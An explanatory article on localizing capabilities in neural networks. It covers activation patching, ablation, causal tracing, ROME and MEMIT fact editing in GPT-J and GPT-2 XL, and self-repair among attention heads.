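# Does a capability localized at one stage of a neural network's computation stay localized elsewhere?

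## What it means to localize a capability

Localizing a capability in a neural network means finding the parts of the network that matter for it. The capability may be recalling a fact, continuing a repeated phrase or imitating a painter's style. The parts may be as small as a single neuron or as large as a range of layers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define the task so that it does not include explaining what the parts compute, which needs a separate investigation.

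Localizing a capability is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers usually measure at one spot, such as one layer, one word of the input or one step in generating an image. Engineers would like to use the results more widely, to correct a wrong fact or remove a dangerous skill. This assumes that the parts found at one spot also account for the behaviour at others, which is only sometimes true.

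### The forward pass of a language model

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. One run from input to output is a forward pass. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on each token position, the place of one token in the sequence, has its own running vector, the residual stream. The layers work on these vectors in order, and each layer adds something:

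*vector after the layer = vector before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP*

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds to it stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and each earlier one, uses them to form a weighted sum of the positions' vectors, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view of the MLP as a memory, in which each neuron responds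 to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to that response. A fact could then be stored in the weights as a detector for "Colosseum" paired with a vector that makes "Rome" a more likely output.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a running sum and the conversion is linear (up to a normalization step), each logit is also a sum, which Ferrando and colleagues write with one term for every head, one for every MLP and one for the original token vector. Researchers can therefore calculate a component's direct contribution to a logit, but this omits its effect through later components that use its output.

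*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical two-layer model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Even in a model this small, the knowledge can reasonably be located in several places. Before the first layer, the information that the text contains "Nobel" exists only at the first position, and afterwards it exists at the second as well. The link from the two words to "Prize" is in the weights of one neuron.

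### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many image generators are diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in stages. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced the version that became the standard starting point. During training, the network receives a real image with a random amount of noise added and learns to predict that noise, with the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction as the penalty. Generation begins with pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it, the procedure subtracts a scaled part of the prediction and usually adds a little fresh noise, and the result goes back into the network. Ho and colleagues repeated this step 1,000 times per image. Large features appeared first and details last.

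The network uses the same weights at every step, but each time it receives a less noisy image and the number of the step. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the network turns the step number into a scale and a shift for its internal values, so the same weights can behave differently at different noise levels.

A second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt's words into vectors. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The model denoises a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels in a single pass. The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net. Its downsampling blocks reduce the image to a coarse grid, a middle block processes the grid, and upsampling blocks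 restore the resolution, using fine detail carried by shortcuts from the downsampling blocks. For the models in *EMoE* (2025), the coarse grid measures 8 by 8, with 1,280 numbers in each cell. The prompt reaches all three parts of the U-Net through cross-attention, which computes weights over the word vectors for each region of the image and passes their weighted sum to that region.

A U-Net with 16 cross-attention layers that runs for 50 steps has 800 points where we can observe the prompt's effect, but only 16 sets of cross-attention weights, because it reuses them at every step.

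### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is the older and simpler test. The researcher overwrites a component's output during a forward pass and checks what the model can no longer do. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary, at least while everything else was running normally. The replacement value can be zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on some other input. In support of the last option, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and averages can put a model into internal states that no real input would produce, and that a failure in such a state may be weak evidence about the component.

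Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda's example starts from two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The first gives the clean run, with the answer "Rome". The second gives the corrupted run, in which the model has lost the information it would need for that answer. (In causal tracing, a variant of the method, the corrupted run uses the original prompt with noise on the subject's tokens.) The researcher saves a component's value from the clean run, inserts it at the same place in the corrupted run, and lets the rest of the pass proceed. If the model now answers "Rome", that value was sufficient to restore the behaviour. The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

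*recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

Researchers also call patching from the clean run into the corrupted one "denoising". This term is unrelated to the denoising steps of an image generator. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one is an ablation with a carefully chosen replacement, and it tests necessity.

A component can be sufficient for a behaviour in this sense without producing it alone. In the Nobel example, restoring only the second-layer neuron brings back "Prize", because the neuron's clean value already contains the results of all the clean computation before it. Restoring only the head that copies "Nobel" doesn't, because the vector for "Peace" is still corrupted. Corrupting the neuron, the head or either word vector breaks the behaviour. Patching in clean values therefore finds only one component of the chain that ablation finds.

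### Two components that each suffice

When components are redundant, the two tests disagree in the opposite direction. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such components to an OR gate, which turns on when at least one of its inputs is on. Either test can be badly misleading on its own.

Let components A and B each output 1 when the prompt mentions the Colosseum and 0 otherwise. A later component, C, adds the two outputs, caps the total at 1 and multiplies by 6. The rest of the model contributes a constant −3, a standing preference for Paris. The metric is the logit difference D, the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris":

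*D = 6 × min(A + B, 1) − 3*

On the Colosseum prompt, D is +3, which gives "Rome" a probability of about 95% if those two cities are the only candidates. On the Louvre prompt, D is −3 and the probability is about 5%. The right-hand column below shows a contrasting model in which C turns on only when both inputs are on (an AND gate). In that model, *D = 6 × max(A + B − 1, 0) − 3*.

| Run | D if either suffices | D if both are needed |
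|---|---|---|
| Clean | +3 | +3 |
| Clean, A ablated | +3 | −3 |
| Clean, B ablated | +3 | −3 |
| Clean, both ablated | −3 | −3 |
| Corrupted | −3 | −3 |
| Corrupted, A restored | +3 | −3 |
| Corrupted, B restored | +3 | −3 |
| Corrupted, both restored | +3 | +3 |

In the first model, a researcher who only ablates single components will conclude that neither A nor B is involved in recalling the Colosseum fact. If the researcher only patches instead, and starts with A, they will find 100% recovery and may conclude that the fact is in A. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this second mistake as a common one. Researchers show by patching that intervening on a set of components changes the behaviour, then call that set *the* mechanism without having shown that it is necessary or that it is the only one. Results in real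 networks are rarely as clear-cut as in the toy model. For instance, other components can offset part of the loss after an ablation, which is called self-repair, so the behaviour partly survives.

The measured recovery also depends on the metric. Suppose C is removed, A and B each add 4 directly to D on the Colosseum prompt, and the rest of the model contributes −1. D is then 7 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and restoring A in the corrupted run raises it to 3. Recovery is 100% by accuracy, since "Rome" is again the top answer. It is 94% by probability, which rises from 27% to 95% against a clean value of 99.9%, and 50% by logit difference.

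Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components add to logits, so a component's share depends less on the others. But they warn that the difference can rise merely because a patch has damaged the model and lowered its confidence in the wrong answer.

### Three claims about location

"The fact is located here" can mean that the information is present here, that the weights here store it, or that a change here alters the behaviour. These claims are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence, and none of them implies another.

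The evidence for presence is typically a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's internal values. However, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out that a probe may learn the task on its own instead of uncovering something the network already represents. Storage is a claim about weights, which stay fixed after training, whereas internal values change with every input. In the Colosseum example, the claim is that particular weights supply the link from "Colosseum" to "Rome". The third claim is about intervention, and the evidence for it comes from ablation, patching or editing the weights.

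Information can be present at a layer whose weights had no part in producing it. If layer 5 writes the answer into the residual stream and nothing deletes it, a probe will still find it at layer 20. Information that is present may also have no effect. In the toy model with the OR gate, A's output shows perfectly whether the prompt mentions the Colosseum, but removing that output changes nothing.

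Knowing where an association is stored is also not enough to determine the other two. A's weights hold the Colosseum association even when the prompt is about soup, but no internal value carries it on that prompt. Erasing the association from A's weights doesn't change the answer, because B still supplies it.

The last and most tempting inference, from effect, is unreliable because editing a component can change an answer even when the component stores nothing about it. Lowering the toy model's constant from −3 to −9 makes the model answer "Paris" to the Colosseum prompt, though the constant contains no information about the Colosseum and stores no fact about it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a similar result in a language model whose truthfulness researchers had been steering by editing 16 attention heads. They picked 24 heads at random and searched for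 the best possible edit to each one alone. For five of the 24, editing the single head worked as well as editing all 16, yet a probe had high accuracy on none of the five. A successful edit showed that a head could be used to control truthfulness, but it was almost no evidence that truthfulness was located there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes a related criticism of confirming a location by editing it. Success doesn't show that the edit had to be made there, that the place was the best one, or that places with stronger localization scores are easier to edit.

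The wording of interpretability papers often blurs the three claims. Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 such papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims that received a valid score, the wording could imply more than the method had established, often through verbs such as "encodes" and "stores" or through the definite article in "the circuit". Under a more lenient coding, the figure was 47%. The seven language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately, and Joshi and colleagues present the result as a finding about the field's vocabulary, not as a criticism of the experiments. Still, a reader who sees "stores" in an abstract should check which of the three claims the experiment tested.

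### Where "elsewhere" can be

A measurement at one spot can fail to carry over in at least five directions.

- The layer can differ. Information that one layer writes may pass unchanged through the next ten, or a later head may move it, or a later MLP may overwrite it.
- The token position can differ. A fact about the Colosseum may matter at the word "Colosseum" early in the pass and at the last word of the prompt later on.
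- In a diffusion model, the denoising step can differ. A block that fixes the composition while the image is mostly noise may have little left to do once the outlines are there.
- The wording of the input can differ. A paraphrase, a translation or a question that needs the fact only as an intermediate step may call on other components.
- The unit of analysis can differ. Researchers have localized behaviours to neurons, heads, whole layers, directions in the residual stream and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a trained tool that splits an internal value into a few active and often interpretable parts. A behaviour that looks scattered in one of these units may look compact in another.

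The network applies the same weights at every token position and denoising step, so a claim about storage that is true at one position or step is true at all of them. Sharing weights does not guarantee the same for claims about presence and effect. For example, a layer may hold the weights that matter for a concept but use them at only a few steps.

Every localization is relative to a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda show that, even for a single fact about the Colosseum's location, changing the corrupted prompt can change which components stand out. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" highlights the components that handle the landmark. Patching between the English prompt and an Italian version of it highlights the components that track the language, and may miss entirely those that recall the fact. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" highlights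 the components that select the attribute.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define localization relative to a description of the network as a graph, a distribution of inputs, and a measure of how far two outputs differ. A localization claim is then a claim that particular parts or paths of the graph are the ones that matter. To test it, they give every supposedly unimportant part the value it would have on a different input and average the resulting change in the output. The proportion explained is one minus the ratio of that average to the change under a baseline claim.

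They applied the test to induction heads, which continue repeated phrases. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", these heads make "athan" more likely to come next. In a two-layer model without MLPs, on 100,000 passages of web text, the simplest textbook account of these heads explained 28.2% of their effect. Allowing for first-layer heads that pass along a transformed copy of a token's own vector raised the figure to 48.6%. The textbook account had identified real components but left out more than half of what they did on ordinary text.

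No single experiment settles all of this. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the evidence for a circuit is strong only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simplified replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples that were not used to find the circuit.

For most scientific purposes, a partial location is useful as long as the researcher says that it is partial. But removing a dangerous capability requires disabling every route to it. Suppose a developer wants a model to lose its knowledge of how to make a weapon, traces that knowledge to component A by patching, and deletes A. If component B is also sufficient, the model still has the knowledge. Even if the developer deletes B too and the model can no longer answer the test questions, a rephrased question may reach the knowledge by a third route that the test questions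 never used. Joshi and colleagues cite similar cases, in which edits to a model failed on paraphrases of the original prompt.

Averages can also hide important failures, since a location may account for a behaviour on nearly every input but not at all on a few. When rare failures matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the largest unexplained effect on any input instead of the mean.

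## Stored facts in GPT-J and the layer to edit

GPT-J is an open language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", it assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. To change such an answer, researchers often look for the layers where the model recalls the fact and alter the weights there. This approach, called locate-then-edit, assumes that those layers are the best ones to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on hundreds of facts and found almost no relationship between where the model recalls a fact and which layer is best to edit.

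### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, the variant of activation patching that uses noise, to find out where GPT models recall facts. It takes three runs on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, "Seattle" gets 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") before the first layer. The rest of the prompt still indicates that the answer is a city, but the model has lost the information about which landmark it is. "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
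3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but patches in the clean value at one chosen layer and token position.

Hase and colleagues use the usual recovery score, applied to probabilities:

*fractional tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (clean − noised)*

Suppose restoring one value raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462 (an invented figure, unlike the other two). The effect is (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5, so restoring that value recovers half of the probability that the noise removed. Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a grid of scores.

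Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from about 27%. Restoring one residual stream vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points on average, with the peak at layer 15. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from them.

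A residual-stream vector includes the outputs of all earlier layers, so restoring it doesn't show which component recalled the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. They also restored residual-stream vectors while keeping the MLP outputs at that position at their noised values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring one in the higher layers worked almost as well as before. Evidently, the MLPs in between had to process clean input for the model to recover the answer. Meng and colleagues inferred that these MLPs receive a vector identifying the subject and add stored properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

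The MLP figures come from windows of neighbouring layers, because restoring the output of one MLP usually had a negligible effect. Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time, and Hase and colleagues usually restored five. Using a window makes the location less precise. With a window of five, the score for layer 10 comes from layers 8 to 12. If layer 12 alone supplied a fact, every window centred on layers 10 to 14 would score highly.

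Windows also distort the scores near the ends of the network. With a window of ten, the score for layer 1 comes from only five layers, while the score for layer 5 comes from all ten, so many facts appear to peak at layer 5. When Hase and colleagues shrank the window, those peaks moved towards layer 1, and a similar cluster of peaks near the end of the network moved from layer 24 towards layer 28.

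### Writing a new fact into an MLP

To test whether the MLPs store facts, Meng and colleagues tried to overwrite some. They built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false replacement. In one record, the edited model should place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain. The records also contain paraphrases, which should produce the new answer, and prompts about similar subjects, which should not.

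Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one weight matrix in one layer. An MLP has two such matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector, which Meng and colleagues call a key. The second matrix, *W*, turns the key into the MLP's output, the value. ROME leaves the first matrix alone and makes *W* return a new value for one key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it proceeds as follows:

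1. Run the model on a set of short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the keys at the last token of the name. The average is *k*.
2. Search by gradient descent for an output vector *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into some other kind of thing.
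3. Replace *W* with a matrix *W′* that returns *v* for *k* and disturbs other stored pairs as little as possible:

*W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)*

The matrix *C* summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. The change to *W* is called "rank one" because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector.

A toy memory whose keys are pairs of numbers shows what the formula does. Let *C* be the identity matrix and let *W* return every key unchanged. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), so *W* returns (1, 0), which stands for Seattle. The edit should make it return (0, 1), for Paris, so Λ is (−1, 1). A landmark with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, because its key doesn't overlap with the Space Needle's. A landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change, so its value moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). In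 a real model, the factor *C⁻¹* reduces this spillover by turning the update away from directions that many keys share.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded in making the false answer more likely than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was paraphrased. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

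Meng and colleagues chose middle layers because the average traces peaked there. They then applied ROME at every combination of layer and token position. Edits generalized best at the subject's last token and layer 18, close to where the traces peaked. They took this match as confirmation that the MLPs in those layers store the facts. But both curves are averages over many facts, and they can match even if the trace of a particular fact contains no information about where to edit it. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit at one of them is weak evidence that the original fact was there.

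*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, because holding the MLPs to their noised outputs had much less effect after layer 8. The paper's method, MEMIT, first finds the change that the residual stream needs at layer 8 to produce the new answer. It then works upwards from layer 3, which supplies a sixth of the change. The next layer supplies a fifth of the remainder, and so on, so that all six contribute roughly equally. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits at once, GPT-J gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases, compared with 21.0% for ROME, which was applied one fact at a time.

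These layer numbers start from 0. Hase and colleagues count from 1, so MEMIT's range in GPT-J becomes layers 4 to 9, and their default layer for ROME is 6.

### Hase and colleagues' test on 652 facts

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the standard range of layers 4 to 9, with some peaking in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Edits within the standard range still changed them.

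For each fact, they applied ROME separately at nine layers spread through the network. They compared each edit's rewrite score with the highest tracing effect at any token position in the same layer. The rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

Facts with a strong trace at layer 6 were no easier to change there than facts with a weak one, although they should have been easier if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to all the edits together. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores (R² = 0.947), and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer explained only another 0.1 percentage points.

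The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the variation explained by the choice of layer therefore probably comes from the difference between layer 28 and the rest. Edits at the other layers rarely failed, so their scores may also have varied too little for tracing results to predict.

The paraphrase scores are a useful check because the choice of layer explains much less of their variation, with an R² of 0.279. The tracing effect alone gave an R² of 0.001. Using both raised R² to 0.303, so tracing explained about 2.4% more of the variation, which is hardly enough to choose a layer by. For the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and similar-subject scores, adding tracing raised R² from 0.620 to 0.629.

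Most facts may be so spread out that any edit hits part of them, so Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.927, and adding tracing raised it to 0.929. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with the ZSRE question dataset, with wider tracing windows, and with ablation that sets MLP outputs to zero.

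These results rule out using a fact's own trace to choose its editing layer, at least for short factual prompts and for models and editing methods like these. ROME changed facts whether or not they traced to the edited layer, which is further evidence that a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored. Tracing may still be right about where the information is during a forward pass. It can also help an editor choose the token position, since it identified the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other positions.

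### Four altered editing tasks

Causal tracing finds an existing fact, so replacing that fact may be the wrong task for it. Hase and colleagues designed four other tasks, each closer to causal tracing in some respect. They tried ROME, MEMIT on five layers, and constrained fine-tuning (ordinary training on the one fact, with a cap on how far each weight can move) on one layer or five. The last column below gives the largest gain in R², across those four methods, from adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer.

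| Task | Subject in the prompt | Goal of the edit | Largest gain in R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Intact | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.032 |

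The fact erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help with deleting it. Erasure is also the task closest to unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

Only fact forcing partly restored the link, and comparing it with fact amplification shows why. Both tasks raise the probability of the true answer, but only fact forcing adds noise to the subject. With fine-tuning on five layers, the gain from tracing was 0.011 for fact amplification and 0.032 for fact forcing. The noise removes the information about which university is meant, so the edit must supply an answer that the rest of the network can't. Causal tracing similarly measures whether a restored value can supply the answer while the subject is still corrupted. But the link remained weak, and with ROME it nearly disappeared, at 0.003. Even for fact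 forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

### Overriding a fact without finding it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh the rest. If layers 16 to 20 together added 5 to the logit of "Seattle", for example, an edit at layer 6 that ended up adding 12 to the logit of "Paris" would change the answer without altering any weights in layers 16 to 20.

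ROME's success at nearly every layer fits this explanation. So does a small example from Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, a tool for inspecting edits. They converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into token scores after each layer. For "Elon Musk was born in", nothing related to South Africa appeared among the unedited model's top ten tokens until layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact in its original place, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one.

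A case study in *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) complicates the idea that an edit works by outweighing the old answer. The study used MEMIT to make Gemma-2-2B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then examined which features changed, using a trained tool that approximates the MLPs with sparse features. The features that became inactive were concentrated at the last token position, in layers 15 to 25. If the edit had only outweighed Paris, we would expect many of the features that promote Paris to stay active. An early edit may instead change what later layers receive, so that they no longer retrieve the old answer. The study covers only one edit, and the tool approximated the edited model less accurately than the original. Still, either mechanism would let an edit succeed away from where the model normally recalls the fact.

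Hase and colleagues did not test their hypothesis, and they gave a reason to doubt it. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the stream. As evidence, they cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Zhao and colleagues, which they say shows that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Meng and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that the order of layers can change with little effect on behaviour, and use it to support their conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact.

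Their other reply is that causal tracing and editing answer different questions. The first is where the model carries a fact during a forward pass, and the second is where a change would best alter the answer. This is a good reason not to treat success at one as proof of the other, but it doesn't explain why the results are unrelated. Different questions often have correlated answers, just as a person's height helps to predict their weight.

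Fact forcing also counts against this reply. If the mismatch between the questions were the whole explanation, making the editing task resemble tracing should have restored most of the link, but the restored link accounted for only about 3% of the variation. A defender could answer that the match was still imperfect, since tracing restores temporary values and editing changes weights. The override hypothesis explains more because it gives a mechanism by which the old fact's location could stop mattering. The two replies are compatible, and the second is a sensible rule for reading results whether or not the first is true.

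The truthfulness experiment in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* also suggests that strong edits can hide differences between locations. With a simple edit computed from average activations, the 16 attention heads a probe had selected did far better than random sets of 16. When the researchers optimized the edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well. ROME also finds its new value by optimization, which may be why it succeeds at so many layers.

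### Newer models

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, to edit each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best on average. The difference was usually small. On CounterFact, the fixed layer's rewrite accuracy was 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in LLaMA2-7B and 100% in Gemma3-12B, compared with 100% for layers chosen fact by fact. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where the fixed layer reached 82.6% instead of 89.0% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% instead of 93.0% in Gemma3-12B.

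The best fixed layer to edit may not be the only place where a fact is stored. For Gemma3-12B on CounterFact, the best layer appeared to be layer 8 in a small sample of facts and layer 35 in the remaining facts. Editing the remaining facts at layer 8 still gave a score of 99.4%.

Datta and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing one layer to edit for a whole dataset: at random, by causal tracing, and by their own gradient-based method. The table gives the overall editing scores on ZSRE. The figure for random choice is the mean score across three layers.

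| Model | Random | Causal tracing | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Average traces therefore contain some information about where to edit, but not the most useful information available. In Gemma3-12B, editing random layers worked better on rephrased questions than editing layers chosen by tracing, at 76.9% against 70.4%. These results don't contradict Hase and colleagues, whose main result concerns differences between facts edited at the same layer, because an average can identify a generally good region of the network even when individual traces don't help.

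Other recent comparisons also find that the value of tracing depends on the model and the method it is compared with. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to Gemma3 succeeded 95.2% of the time at layers chosen by tracing, 94.8% in the last three layers, and 96.0% when layers were chosen separately for each input. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), tracing scores correlated with editing success across layers in one model that fills in masked text, but much less in another.

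Researchers still use causal tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) does so for three model families, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. In Qwen3, instruction training moved the causal tracing peak from layer 8 to layer 14, so a layer chosen for the base version may not suit the instruction-trained one.

The traced layer can also change when only the wording changes. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are a handful of examples, and the layers generally fell in the same broad region, but the variation makes it hard to say that a single layer holds the fact.

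The same effect is more systematic for rules. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules that a model can express as a formula, a description in words or an instance. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and instances in layers 13 to 15. The researchers therefore edited the two groups of layers separately. But ROME can often edit single facts successfully at layers far from the traced one, so tracing the forms of a rule to different layers doesn't by itself show that rules need two edits.

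## Attention heads that share a job or take it over

An edit can change a fact without touching the place where the model normally recalls it. Removing the components that seem to produce a behaviour can also leave that behaviour almost intact. The best-studied case is in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it answers "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three heads that copy the name to the output. The model did nearly as well after they removed all three.

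### The indirect-object circuit

The task is to name the indirect object, the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference between the right name and the other one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find heads that carry out these steps. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another chosen component. Their circuit has 26 heads, and three groups do most of the work:

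- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and register that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the next group's attention to "John".
- Name-mover heads, at the end of the prompt, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The name movers are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, where L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to the same name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called these heads negative name movers and guessed that they limit the loss from confident mistakes.

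To remove the name movers, the researchers replaced their outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed the information about which name was the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%. The researchers then repeated the path patching and identified the eight heads that now had the largest direct influence on the answer, which they called backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two mostly followed the subject.

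A common way to validate a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and compare its output with the whole model's, but this would have missed the backup heads. Wang and colleagues tried it on a simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads. That circuit's average logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, which was 0.46 away. But removing one group of heads at a time hurt the simpler circuit's performance much more than the whole model's. They therefore proposed a stricter test, completeness, which requires that removing any subset of the circuit's heads affect the circuit and the whole model alike. Even the 26-head circuit failed this test when they searched for the worst subsets, with a largest gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

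### Measuring self-repair

How much did other components offset the loss? Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, answer this by comparing two quantities. A head's direct effect is its direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token. The other quantity is the change in that logit when the researcher ablates the head and lets the rest of the forward pass respond:

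*self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect*

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit and ablation reduces this effect to zero. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Later parts of the computation have offset 60% of the expected drop, and a researcher who looked only at the ablation result would underestimate the head's direct effect by 60%.

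In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already found self-repair in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated each layer's attention output and each MLP in turn, replacing the original values with values from other prompts. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 increased the contribution of those in layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Self-repair was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

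Only part of this response came from other heads taking over. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's leading answer, and they lowered it less after an ablation. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response, more than at any other layer. Almost all of that response came from these MLPs.

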